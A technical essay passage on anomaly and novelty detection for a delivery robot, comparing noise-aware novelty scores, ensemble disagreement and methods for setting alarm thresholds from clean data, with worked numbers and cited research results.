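The noisy-TV experiments measure what happens when an agent seeks high scores. In a robot with a detector, the score triggers alarms instead of rewarding the robot. The robot therefore has no reason to visit the awning, but its deliveries take it past anyway.

If the robot passes the awning 30 times per shift and each pass takes two seconds, a detector that checks ten times a second has 20 chances to alarm on each pass. On a windy day it will alarm nearly every time. That makes about 30 false events a shift from one awning, three times the 9.6 that a person looking after ten robots has time to answer. Burda and colleagues' agents could waste a lot of time on the television and still sometimes learn the maze, but an alarm budget allows much less waste.

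Stopping can make matters worse. If the robot halts beside the awning and needs ten seconds without an alarm before it can move on, it may stand there until the wind drops. A curious agent, which is rewarded for novelty, might stay in the same spot because the moving awning keeps looking new.

A curious agent usually keeps training its model as it explores, so it seeks out places less as it learns to predict them. But engineers often freeze a detector's model before deployment, so even a learnable surprise, such as a new type of kerb, can keep causing alarms until they retrain the model.

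In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, the agent stops learning before deployment and starts again when its detector finds a novelty. One of the detector's two triggers is a state where the model's prediction fails on more than two consecutive visits. This limit was chosen as a compromise between false alarms and missed novelties. It is sensible in a grid world with fixed rules, where a key that fails three times has probably stopped working. At the awning, where even a perfect model fails on 55% of visits, three failures in a row would occur after only about 11 visits on average if the visits are independent.

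## Choosing a score that separates noise from unfamiliarity

The awning keeps setting off alarms because the detector applies the same 3-centimetre limit to flapping cloth and a brick wall. A better score would allow for the awning's movement in the wind without loosening the limit for the wall. Researchers have proposed several such scores, mostly for curious agents rather than for alarms, and each filters out some real novelty along with the noise.

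### Dividing the error by the expected noise

The simplest remedy is a model that predicts how much the outcome will vary as well as its average. If y is the outcome, p the prediction and v the predicted variance, the score is:

score = (y − p)² / v

The square root of the score is the error in standard deviations. A perfect model scores 1 on average at the awning, where v is 25, and also at a wall where the measured distance has a standard deviation of half a centimetre and v is 0.25. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations gives one false alarm in 100,000 checks at both places. That threshold is 22 centimetres at the awning but only 2.2 centimetres at the wall. A 20-centimetre error at the wall is 40 standard deviations.

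Nobody labels the noise in a recording, so the network has to infer it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a network with one output for the average and another for the logarithm of the variance, and trained it to minimise:

loss = (y − p)² / (2v) + (λ/2) log v

Without the second term, the network could lower its loss by predicting ever-larger noise. The logarithm penalizes large v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the squared error averages E in some situation, the loss is lowest at v = E/λ. With λ = 1, the network learns to predict its own average squared error. This equals the noise only if the network has already learned the correct average outcome. If the robot's braking model can only fit a straight line, v will include its errors at high speed as though they were noise, and the detector will not flag them.

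The score that Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave their agent subtracts the variance instead of dividing by it:

score = (y − p)² − ηv

With the weight η set to 1, a perfect model scores 0 on average everywhere. In the paired-digit test, the random pairs ended up scoring the same as the predictable ones. In small grid mazes with a noisy television, the agent rewarded with this score kept exploring, while an agent rewarded for raw error made little progress. An average of zero suits a curious agent, which collects its reward over many visits. But a detector judges each visit separately, and the subtraction doesn't reduce the spread of scores between visits. With the old limit of 3 centimetres (9 when squared), the awning would still cause an alarm on about 24% of visits.

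Allowing for noise makes real changes harder to detect where readings are noisy. Suppose a bracket bends and the awning hangs 5 centimetres lower from then on. That change is only one standard deviation. The average divided score rises from 1 to 2, and at the 4.4 threshold the detector raises an alarm on about one visit in 3,200. At 30 visits a shift, the first alarm takes more than 100 shifts on average. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the change on half of visits would cause false alarms on 29% of ordinary visits. At the wall, the same 5-centimetre shift would be ten standard deviations, and the detector would catch it immediately.

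The score can also fail if outcomes don't cluster around their average. At the garden gate, the prediction of 5 centimetres is always off by 5, so v is 25 and every push scores 1, which stops the false alarms. But if the gate catches on a stone for the first time and the robot moves 5 centimetres, which has never happened before, the score is 0, the lowest possible.

Finally, v is itself a prediction, and it may be wrong in unfamiliar places. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which noise estimates became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, especially for models that predict quantities rather than categories. If v is too high on the robot's first cobblestones, the detector will treat a large error there as noise.

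### Disagreement between models

Another remedy is to train several models and measure how far apart their predictions are. Suppose each model i predicts an average μᵢ and a variance vᵢ. If we pick one of the models at random and then draw an outcome from its prediction, the *law of total variance* gives the variance of the result:

total variance = average of the vᵢ + variance of the μᵢ

The average of the vᵢ estimates the noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the μᵢ is the ensemble disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

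Suppose each model is trained on its own 100 independent visits to the awning and predicts the average height from those visits. An average of 100 independent heights has a variance of 25/100, or 0.25, so the models' predictions typically fall about half a centimetre from the true average. The total variance is 25 from noise plus 0.25 from disagreement. With 10,000 visits per model, the disagreement would fall to 0.0025 while the noise stayed at 25. A detector that scores disagreement therefore raises no alarm at the awning. On cobblestones absent from every model's training data, the predictions might have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, which gives a disagreement of 100.

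This works only if the models differ in the right way. If they all learned from the same 100 visits, they would agree exactly, although their shared average would probably be off by about half a centimetre. Engineers often train on the same data, using a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and other randomness in training. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the uncertainty this misses in three image classifiers and one news classifier. In these classifiers, deep ensembles captured the uncertainty from training randomness well but missed the uncertainty from the choice of training data, which was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large.

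A bigger problem is that all the models can be wrong together. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, separate this shared error from the other two parts. Applied to squared error, their result concerns an outcome simulated by a randomly chosen model and its distance from the true average:

expected squared distance = bias + disagreement + noise

Here the bias is the squared gap between the ensemble's average prediction and the true average. If the shopkeeper fits a new awning overnight that hangs 10 centimetres lower, the bias is 100 and the other two parts are 0.25 and 25. An engineer can calculate those two from the models alone, but needs information about the real awning to find the bias.

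A jammed wheel causes the same difficulty. Disagreement between the models depends on the state and the command, not on what happens next. On a familiar street, every model predicts that the robot will move ten centimetres, so disagreement is low even when the jammed wheel lets it move only two.

Haider and colleagues found a similar weakness in four simulated control tasks with severe disturbances, such as heavier limbs or altered commands. They scored each step by the spread of an ensemble's predictions, including its predicted noise. This score's AUROC was 0.74 at best and no better than chance in two tasks, while a score that used the actual outcome reached 0.85 to 0.96. They suspect that the models often made similar, overconfident mistakes. In CartPole, the controller also corrected the disturbances well enough to keep the cart in familiar states, so the models' predictions differed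 little.

### The nearest of many simulated outcomes

The outcome-based score in that comparison comes from Haider and colleagues' own detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM. It has five networks, each with its own starting weights and its own random sample of the recording. Each network predicts an average and a variance for every quantity in the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, compares all 1,000 with what actually happened, and keeps the smallest error:

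score = smallest, over the 1,000 draws, of the mean squared difference from the actual state

If a step is scored by the smallest error among the draws, one accurate draw is enough for the step to count as ordinary. Where outcomes are noisy, the draws spread over the usual range, so one of them is likely to be close to the actual outcome. The smallest error worked better than the mean, median or largest error in all of Haider and colleagues' scenarios.

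It also worked better than calculating the outcome's probability directly from the predicted distributions. The gap was smallest in CartPole, whose state has 5 quantities, and largest in a simulated running robot with 23. Haider and colleagues explain that when a state has many quantities, even normal outcomes get a very low probability, so tiny prediction errors can change the score a lot.

With enough draws, one will land near almost any outcome, including a novel one. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this but did not see it happen with 200 draws per network, which is few for states with so many quantities. For a single quantity, 1,000 draws is too many. If the awning's edge is 5 centimetres from its average height, the nearest draw from a perfect model is typically about a tenth of a millimetre away. The score hardly rises until the edge is about 16 centimetres from the average, which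 is about as far as the draws reach.

Disagreement among the networks also makes this score more lenient. On cobblestones, the five networks' draws may be so spread out that one lands near the outcome by luck. PEDM is therefore better suited to detecting a familiar street that responds in a new way than to detecting an unfamiliar street.

### Learning to copy a random network

Random network distillation, which Bhaskara and Wang tested, does not predict what will happen next. If f is the fixed random network and f̂ is the one that learns to copy it, the score for an observation s′ is the copying error:

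score = ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖²

Because f always gives the same output for the same input, the target contains no noise, and the error on familiar observations can shrink towards zero. The method depends on the copy, f̂, being accurate only near its training data, because if f̂ matched f everywhere, the error would also be small on unfamiliar observations.

At the awning, the height is now an input instead of something to predict. Once the training data cover the usual range of heights, every height in that range gets a low score, even if the heights follow one another at random. The method fails on inputs that never repeat, such as Bhaskara and Wang's random pictures. The score also doesn't depend on whether an observation should have followed from the last command. If a robot's wheel jams on pavement it has crossed many times, the score stays low. It also stays low if the awning hangs 5 centimetres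 lower, because most of its heights are still within the familiar range.

### Learning progress

Hou and colleagues built on Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement instead of error. Their agent has a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation, and an error model, which estimates how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The error model learns from a queue of recent errors. The score is:

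score = expected log error before the update − log error after the update

"Error" here means the mean squared error over all the numbers in an observation. If the model's prediction for the awning improves from 10 centimetres off to 5, the expected squared error falls from 125 to 50, so the progress is roughly log 125 − log 50, or 0.92. Going from 2 centimetres off to a perfect prediction adds only 0.15. After that, the progress averages zero, although the awning still flaps.

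Hou and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions with independent, normally distributed noise, the score is at least a fixed multiple of the information the model gains, and is zero when it gains none. The proof depends on using the error model's estimate. If the agent instead used the actual error of one earlier model, the score could be negative even though the model had gained information.

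In the paired-digit test, the random and predictable pairs got similar scores from the start, and both reached zero after about 150 steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' score took about 400 steps to reach zero and was higher for the random pairs for part of that time. In the 3D maze, which had 2,176 states, agents using learning progress visited the most states with either kind of noise, averaging 1,434 with state noise and 1,340 with action-triggered noise. Without noise, a rival method visited the most by a narrow margin, averaging 1,276.

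Hou and colleagues' MountainCar results show the cost more clearly:

| Score used as reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |

Without noise, ensembles explored much more than learning progress did. The ranking with noise is uncertain because the result for learning progress varied by 14.6 points either way over the five runs. In the Atari experiments, which used 128 runs, learning progress did best in four of six comparisons. In Space Invaders, noise lowered learning progress's score by 3.9%, while the method that had scored highest without noise lost its entire score.

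These experiments tested exploration, and the score is less suitable for alarms. A model frozen before deployment makes no progress. If the model keeps learning, the score falls when a wheel jams and rises only once the model has started to adapt. For example, if the robot moves two centimetres instead of ten, and the squared error jumps from its usual value of about 1 to 64, the score is log 1 − log 64, or −4.2. A detector could raise an alarm on strongly negative scores, but it would then be comparing the error with its usual size, much as dividing by the variance does.

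### Changes in the noise itself

Sometimes the average stays the same and only the noise changes. Suppose a rope snaps and the awning starts swinging with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres instead of 5. The robot may now get caught in it. Disagreement is still 0.25, because the models and their inputs haven't changed. Even if engineers trained new models on 100 visits each after the rope snapped, disagreement would be only 225/100, or 2.25.

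Scores that use the outcome do respond. The average divided score rises from 1 to 9, and the detector raises an alarm on about 14% of visits instead of one in 100,000. PEDM also responded strongly when Haider and colleagues added random noise to the sensor readings in seven simulated tasks.

A drop in noise is harder to detect. If the camera freezes on an image of the awning at its average height, the prediction error falls to almost nothing and none of these scores rises. The detector would have to flag several very small errors in a row, since a single small error is normal.

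### How well the two uncertainties separate

Dividing by predicted variance and measuring disagreement both rely on separate estimates of noise and ignorance. Much of the evidence against such estimates comes from image classifiers, which output probabilities instead of quantities. For classifiers, researchers usually replace variance with entropy:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

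If two models each give a 50% chance that an object is a kerb, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it counts as noise. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits of it come from disagreement between the models.

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two across many methods, including an ensemble trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the inputs in the same order, so if the correlation is near 0.999, a detector will raise almost the same alarms with either estimate. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at identifying unfamiliar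 inputs.

The estimates could still be right, since unfamiliar photographs may be more ambiguous. But a robot that passes the awning every day gets very noisy input in a very familiar place, so it needs a noise estimate that can be high when its unfamiliarity estimate is low.

Researchers also disagree about what the estimates should measure. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a model that has narrowed the possibilities to two: an event is certain to happen, or it is certain not to. The model's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if defined as disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but almost zero if defined by how many remain. Researchers similarly disagree about the straight-line braking model's remaining error. Some count it as aleatoric because more data won't remove it, and others count it as epistemic because a better model would.

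*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* adds that the terms in the entropy formula only estimate how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data, and that these estimates can be very inaccurate. In its tests with models simple enough to solve exactly, the estimates were poor with little data and improved as the data grew to 1,000 examples. This is a problem for a novelty detector, which relies on the estimates most where it has the least data.

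Results from medical imaging are more favourable. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of methods for outlining structures in lung, throat and eye images. They checked whether the uncertainty estimate that should suit each task in theory did better in practice. For example, epistemic uncertainty should be better than aleatoric at identifying altered images or images from a different camera. The theoretically suited estimate usually did better, and ensembles did best overall, on this check and on the tasks themselves. Christensen and colleagues suggest that training each network in an ensemble from a different starting point makes the networks' predictions more diverse.

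However, the check doesn't directly measure whether the two estimates are independent. In every combination that included a method for epistemic uncertainty, the epistemic part averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric part, so their total mostly reflected noise. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant did not help. An engineer who wants a detector to respond to disagreement should therefore score disagreement separately instead of adding it to the noise estimate.

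The evidence from agents is less direct and comes entirely from simulations. In MountainCar, noise reduced exploration far less in agents rewarded for disagreement than in agents rewarded for error on inverse dynamics features. Disagreement therefore seems to filter out much of the noise, though not all. An agent also has an advantage over an image classifier, which usually never learns the right answer for a new photograph. The delivery robot observes the result of its command a tenth of a second later, so it can check its prediction even if its uncertainty estimates are poor.

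### Using two scores together

A detector can use both disagreement and an outcome-based score, since disagreement can miss a jammed wheel and outcome-based scores can miss an unfamiliar street. Disagreement can raise an alarm before the robot moves onto the cobblestones, and the divided error can raise one if the wheels then respond strangely.

The score should divide the squared error by the noise variance alone, not by the total of noise and disagreement. If the robot's prediction is off by 10 centimetres on cobblestones, where the noise variance is 25 and the disagreement is 100, the squared error is 100. Dividing it by the noise gives 4, while dividing it by the total of 125 gives 0.8, which is lower than the average score on an ordinary street.

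The engineer also has to split the allowed false alarms between the two scores. If the robot can have one false alarm per 100,000 steps, each score can have one per 200,000. With normally distributed errors, this raises the threshold for the divided error only from about 4.4 to 4.6 standard deviations.

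## Setting the threshold from normal data alone

The threshold of 4.4 standard deviations relied on errors following a normal distribution. Real novelty scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so engineers need to set the threshold from recordings. They can record plenty of normal driving but have no recordings of the novelty they want to detect.

### Why the examples are missing

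If engineers had labelled scores from both normal and novel steps, they could see where the two distributions overlap and pick a threshold. Liu and colleagues note that most applications have no labelled novel cases, which is why the detection problem arises. Once engineers have recorded and labelled a danger, they can build a detector for that known fault.

Engineers can invent novelties instead, for example by jamming a wheel on purpose. Suppose the robot normally moves 10 centimetres per step, with a standard deviation of half a centimetre, and the jam cuts this to 2 centimetres. The error is 16 standard deviations, so a threshold of 8 standard deviations would catch the jam and almost never alarm on normal steps. But a worn drive belt that shortens each step by 3 centimetres produces an error of only 6 standard deviations, and the detector would alarm on about 2% of those steps. With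 a threshold of 4.4, it would alarm on about 95%. The jam led the engineers to overestimate how large a dangerous error would be, so they set the threshold too high.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also object that tuning requires at least implicit knowledge of the novelties to come. They compared their detector with RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), which predicts each observed quantity with an ensemble and adds up the errors over time. The thresholds they chose for RIQN ranged from 0.1 to 0.0000001 across their simulated environments, so an engineer could not simply reuse one environment's threshold in another.

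A program can also learn to set the threshold, but it needs labels too. In *ADT*, Yang, Howley and Schukat (2023) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to switch a detector's threshold between 0, which flags practically everything, and 1, which flags nothing. The agent did very well on three real datasets, using less than 1% of the data for training. Its reward depends on the numbers of correct and incorrect alarms, and its input includes how often its recent decisions were right or wrong. A robot on the street doesn't have that information until somebody has checked both its latest alarms and the cases it didn't flag.

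### A quantile of the clean scores

A *quantile* threshold is the score that a chosen share of normal steps stays below. Setting one requires only clean runs:

1. Record clean runs on the routes, and in the weather and light, where the robot will work.
2. Set some whole runs aside. Splitting by step would put nearly identical moments in both parts.
3. Train the model on the remaining runs, then freeze it.
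4. Compute the novelty score for every step of the runs set aside.
5. Sort these scores and choose the threshold that leaves the allowed share of them above it.

The held-out runs matter because a model usually predicts its own training data better than new data, so a threshold based on training scores would be too low. Liu and colleagues use an isolation forest, a detector made of many random decision trees. They avoid setting data aside by scoring each clean example with only the trees that did not train on it.

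If there are n held-out scores and the threshold is the r-th highest, the chance that the next normal score exceeds it is:

r / (n + 1)

If the threshold is the kth highest of n held-out normal scores, a new normal score exceeds it with probability k/(n + 1), because the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The formula works for any distribution, provided there are no ties and the order of the scores carries no information. With ten shifts of held-out driving, or 2.88 million scores, setting the threshold at the tenth highest score gives about one false alarm per shift.

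### How much clean driving this takes

That result is an average over possible recordings, and a particular recording may have been unusually quiet. To certify a threshold, engineers need an upper limit on its false-positive rate. If the true rate is p and steps are independent, the chance of seeing no alarms in n normal steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n normal steps without an alarm, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

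One false alarm per shift is a rate of 1 in 288,000 steps, so certifying it takes 3 × 288,000 = 864,000 independent steps, or 24 hours of driving. But successive steps are not independent. If only one step in 100 adds independent information, certifying the rate takes 2,400 hours.

| Allowed false-alarm steps | Independent steps needed | Driving time if all are independent | Driving time if 1 in 100 is |
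|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 per shift | 90,000 | 2.5 hours | 250 hours |
| 1 per shift | 864,000 | 24 hours | 2,400 hours |
| 1 per 10 shifts | 8.64 million | 240 hours | 24,000 hours |

These figures apply only if the recording contains no alarms. If it contains one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and certifying one false alarm per shift takes 38 hours of independent steps instead of 24. Engineers who retrain the model after seeing that alarm need a new recording.

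The 2,400 hours are needed to certify a limit on the share of steps that alarm, and that limit may be stricter than the operator needs. If alarms come in ten-second bursts of 100 steps, an average of one alarmed step per shift means one burst every 100 shifts. If the operator can tolerate one interruption per shift, 24 hours of normal data without an interruption are enough, provided that interruptions occur independently and at a steady rate.

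Weather can easily violate that condition. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera on one day in 30. A 24-hour test split into three eight-hour shifts on separate days has a 90% chance of missing every such day. The robot could pass the test and then raise dozens of alarms the first time the sun is low and bright.

Liu and colleagues use a limit on the false-positive rate that holds for every possible threshold at once, which is convenient but much looser. It adds √(ln(4/δ) / 2n) to the rate seen in the recording, where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5% and 864,000 independent steps, this adds 0.16 percentage points, or about 460 false alarms per shift. The 3/n rule is therefore a better choice for engineers who need very low rates.

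### The highest clean score

The simplest choice is to set the threshold at the highest held-out score, so that the detector raises no alarms on the recording. PEDM, the nearest-draw detector described earlier, uses a maximum-score threshold, which delays detection somewhat. The 3/n rule applies here too, because a threshold at the highest of n independent scores has a false-positive rate above p only if all n scores fall below the level that gives exactly p, which again has probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

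If the threshold is the highest score in the normal recording, a longer recording tends to raise it, and the detector then misses more anomalies. With normally distributed errors, the highest score is typically around 4.6 standard deviations after one shift and 5.5 after 100 shifts. It can grow much faster for other distributions. If the chance of exceeding a score is inversely proportional to the square of the score, 100 times as much data raises the highest score about tenfold.

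A single bad step can also set the threshold. If a passer-by kicks the robot during a supposedly clean run, the detector will miss any anomaly that scores lower than the kick. Using the tenth highest score from ten shifts reduces this risk, although a kick that disturbs more than nine steps would still affect the threshold. This estimate is also steadier. If steps are independent, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 1.6 per shift, compared with 3 when using the highest score from one shift.

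Engineers should look at the video behind the highest scores before they accept a threshold. They should remove the kick from the normal data but keep the dazzle. If they remove the dazzle because it looks strange, the threshold drops and the next dazzle causes a false alarm.

### Extrapolating the tail

An operator may want one false alarm per 100 shifts but have only one shift of recordings. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually high or low values, offers a way to estimate scores beyond the recorded ones. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett theorem, concerns the highest of many independent values from the same distribution. If the rescaled maximum approaches a fixed distribution as the number of values grows, that distribution is Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull.

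In practice, engineers fit a curve to the highest scores and read the threshold off it. Boult and colleagues, in their 2022 work on a simulated pole-balancing cart, use a Weibull distribution with a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. The threshold that a share p of the fitted extreme values stays below is:

threshold = μ + σ × (−ln(1 − p))^(1/ξ)

Suppose the 100 highest scores in one shift fit a Weibull distribution with location 2, scale 0.25 and shape 1. For one false alarm per shift, one in 100 of these scores should exceed the threshold, so the threshold is the distribution's 99th percentile, 3.15. For one false alarm per 100 shifts, it is the 99.99th percentile, 4.30, which may be higher than any score in the recording.

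The extrapolation depends on the shape, which can't be estimated precisely from 100 scores. If the true shape is 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point at 3.15, the threshold of 4.30 gives one false alarm every 54 shifts instead of every 100. Dependence between scores can cause larger errors. If the 100 highest scores all come from three four-second dazzles, the fit is effectively based on three events.

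Boult and colleagues' agent pushes a cart around a floor to keep a pole upright while balls move about and sometimes hit it. They tracked 64 quantities, including positions, speeds and prediction errors, over the first 40 steps of 3,000 normal trials. For each quantity, they fitted a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values. The probabilities were too noisy to use one trial at a time, so they compared the distribution of probabilities in each new trial with the distribution in normal trials, and accumulated the evidence over successive trials.

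In 360 test runs, each with normal trials followed by novel ones, this detector raised no false alarms. It caught every novelty that involved changes to the balls themselves or to how they moved. It caught only about 2% of the changes to relations or interactions between objects, but these rarely affected the agent's performance. Boult and colleagues also built an otherwise identical version that used normal distributions and ignored deviations below three standard deviations. Across the six settings they report, this version raised a false alarm in 17% to 33% of runs and detected the novelty in all the others.

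This is good evidence that the shape of the tail matters, but weaker evidence that the false-alarm rate is low enough for the robot. With no false alarms in 360 runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is one in 120 runs. The detector also avoided false alarms partly by accumulating evidence, which made it slower. On average it took 3.8 trials to detect changed balls and 8.6 to detect changed movements, compared with 2.7 and 4.9 for the version with normal distributions.

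Boult and colleagues also caution that the Weibull distribution suits values with a known limit, while some of their quantities, such as maximum speed, have no obvious limit. They used it for all of them because it was simple and worked well enough. Yang and colleagues are less impressed by extreme value methods in general, and report that thresholds set this way were only slightly better than fixed ones in their experiments.

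### Different thresholds for different phases

Normal scores can depend on what the robot is doing. Zollicoffer and colleagues expected the scores from their world models to be higher in the first few steps of an episode, when the model has little history to predict from. In their normal environments, the scores dropped quickly or were low from the start.

Suppose the delivery robot spends 1% of its steps manoeuvring at people's doors, where its movement errors have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the rest on the street, where the standard deviation is half a centimetre. A single threshold that gives one false alarm per 100,000 steps overall must be about 6.6 centimetres. That is 13 standard deviations on the street, so practically all the false alarms will happen at doors.

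Setting a separate threshold for each phase fixes this. If the operator gives each phase half of the allowed false alarms, the threshold is about 7 centimetres at doors and 2.3 centimetres on the street. The detector loses very little sensitivity at doors and becomes nearly three times as sensitive everywhere else.

But engineers need enough clean data from each phase. With this split, the detector can raise a false alarm on one door step in 2,000. Certifying that rate takes 6,000 independent door steps, which the robot collects in about 17 hours of driving. If the operator instead wants a rate of one in 100,000 within each phase, collecting the door steps alone takes 833 hours.

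The robot must also identify which phase it is in. If a fault makes it wrongly register that it has reached a door, the looser threshold applies while there is a fault to detect. It is safer to take the phase from the delivery schedule and the robot's position than from the sensor that the detector is checking.

### A threshold from the world model

Zollicoffer and colleagues tried to remove the tuned threshold. Their detector uses DreamerV2, a world model that keeps a summary h of past events and turns each new camera image x into a compact code z. The model can estimate z from both the history and the image, from either one alone, or from neither. The detector compares these estimates using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical.

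Writing h₀ for an empty history, the detector treats a step as normal if:

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

The left side is how much the image changes the estimate that the model made from history alone. The first term on the right is the model's error with neither history nor image, and the second is its error with the image alone. If we move the second term to the left, the condition is that the error with only history plus the error with only the image should be no more than the error with neither.

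On a familiar street, the three divergences might be 0.5 with history alone, 2 with the image alone and 10 with neither. The left side is 0.5 and the right side is 10 − 2 = 8, so the detector raises no alarm because the left side is smaller. If the pavement suddenly ends, the divergences might be 9, 4 and 10. The left side is then 9 and the right side is 6, so the detector raises an alarm. If the right side is negative, the detector always raises an alarm, because the left side can't be negative.

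The world-model bound had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in ordinary conditions in every environment tested. RIQN's rate averaged 31% in four Atari games and 28% in simulated robot control, and was 52% in a small grid world. Part of the gap may come from RIQN's settings, since a higher threshold would have given fewer false alarms and slower detection. RIQN reacted faster in some tasks. When the pole in a cart-and-pole task became heavier, RIQN raised an alarm after about 6 steps, compared with about 50 for the world-model bound, but its false-positive rate in that task reached 68%.

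A false alarm rate reported as "at most 1%" could still mean 2,880 false alarms per shift. The true rate may be far lower, but engineers would have to measure it on clean runs, as they would for any other threshold. If the measured rate is too high, the bound has no setting they can adjust. They could add a safety margin, but they would need to choose its size.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also analysed halting speed, by which they mean the computing time per step, not the number of steps before an alarm. Their bound ran about 1,340 times faster than RIQN in simulated robot control and 512 times faster in the Atari games. RIQN is slow because it computes a separate score for every observed quantity and tracks each one over time. Speed matters for a robot that has a tenth of a second per check, but a detector that needs 50 steps of evidence still takes five seconds to raise an alarm.

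Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not a strict guarantee. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the bound can fail without any novelty. The bound also depends on the model's training data. In one grid world, an agent had always walked through a door from left to right and had never seen the door's other side, so the detector flagged that view as novel. Training from both sides of the door raised the detector's accuracy from 49% to 91%.

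### What can be guaranteed about missed alarms

A threshold set on clean data limits false alarms but says nothing about missed ones. Liu and colleagues' comparison of clean data with an unlabelled mixture, such as logs from robots already at work, does limit them. Write F₀(s) for the share of clean scores at or below s, Fₘ(s) for the same share in the unlabelled mixture, and α for the share of the mixture that is novel. The share of novel scores at or below s is then:

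Fₐ(s) = (Fₘ(s) − (1 − α) × F₀(s)) / α

Suppose a tenth of the mixture is novel, and a threshold of 3 is above 99% of the clean scores and 90% of the mixture scores. Then Fₐ is (0.90 − 0.9 × 0.99) / 0.1, or 0.09, so the detector would miss 9% of novel cases. To miss at most 5%, the engineers need to lower the threshold. The method picks the highest threshold that meets the target, which keeps false alarms as low as the target allows.

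If the engineers know only that α is at most 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.54, so they would believe that the detector misses over half of the novel cases and would lower the threshold much further than necessary. The detection guarantee still holds, provided that novel cases tend to score higher than normal ones. But in Liu and colleagues' tests on six standard datasets, overestimating α by at most 0.01 raised the detection rate by at most 4.7 percentage points and raised the false-positive rate by as much as 24.6 points.

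The false-positive rate also depends heavily on the score. With the correct α and a target of 95% detection, the rate ranged from 0.06% to 85% across those datasets. The guarantee also holds for a bad detector, but only because such a detector can meet the target by raising alarms nearly all the time.

Engineers cannot, in general, work out α, the share of novel cases in the mixture, from the data, because any larger share would fit equally well if the extra "novel" cases scored like normal ones. Liu and colleagues tested several estimators that rely on novel and normal cases being reasonably distinct, and most worked well with enough data. A guarantee, however, requires an upper limit on α from outside knowledge. It also requires future novelties to resemble those in the mixture, so Liu and colleagues say that it makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose a novelty that the detector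 has never faced.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on learning without a mixture in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. If the normal and novel distributions are allowed to overlap, no training method can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error for every possible pair of distributions, however much normal data it has. For example, the robot may move 6 centimetres instead of 10 because of wet leaves, which are normal, or because of a failing motor. The best response depends on how often each occurs, but clean runs contain no information about failing motors.

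Fang and colleagues also prove that ruling out overlap is not enough for many common detectors, including typical neural networks, when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend this result to detectors of any type, even if the amount of data needed can vary without limit from case to case. This is because every finite recording leaves gaps between its observations, and a novelty could lie in any of them.

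Garov and Chaudhuri show that further assumptions make detection possible. If every novel observation is more than some distance τ from every normal one, the detector can raise an alarm whenever an observation is more than τ from everything in the clean recording. This rule never misses a novelty, and its false alarms become rarer as the recording covers more of the normal range. If that range also has a known maximum size, engineers can work out in advance how much data they need. Detection is also possible without a minimum distance if the normal or the novel distribution is smooth enough and the two do not overlap.

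But τ depends on an assumption about novelties that nobody has seen, so it brings back the guess that using the jammed wheel was supposed to avoid. The assumption is plausible for photographs of very different subjects, but less plausible for a drive belt that wears out gradually, because its first slips look like ordinary driving. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data has favourable properties. Engineers would have to check whether their own robot's data has them.

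### Guarantees that fail when steps are dependent

The 3/n rule, the Fisher–Tippett theorem as stated above, Liu and colleagues' guarantee, and Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results all assume independent observations. Applying them to every step of a drive overstates the certainty that the data supports, because each score usually resembles the last one. The r/(n + 1) formula can fail for the same reason. Dropping the independence assumption doesn't avoid the impossibility results, since they already hold in the easier case where observations are independent.

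One remedy is to treat a whole shift as a single observation. Engineers record the highest score in each of m clean shifts and set the threshold at the largest of these. If the next shift's highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the m + 1, the chance of any false alarm in that shift is at most 1/(m + 1). With 19 clean shifts, this limit is 5%, however strongly the steps within a shift depend on one another. Engineers can also fit an extreme value distribution to the shift maxima instead of the individual scores, so that a four-second dazzle counts once instead of 40 times.

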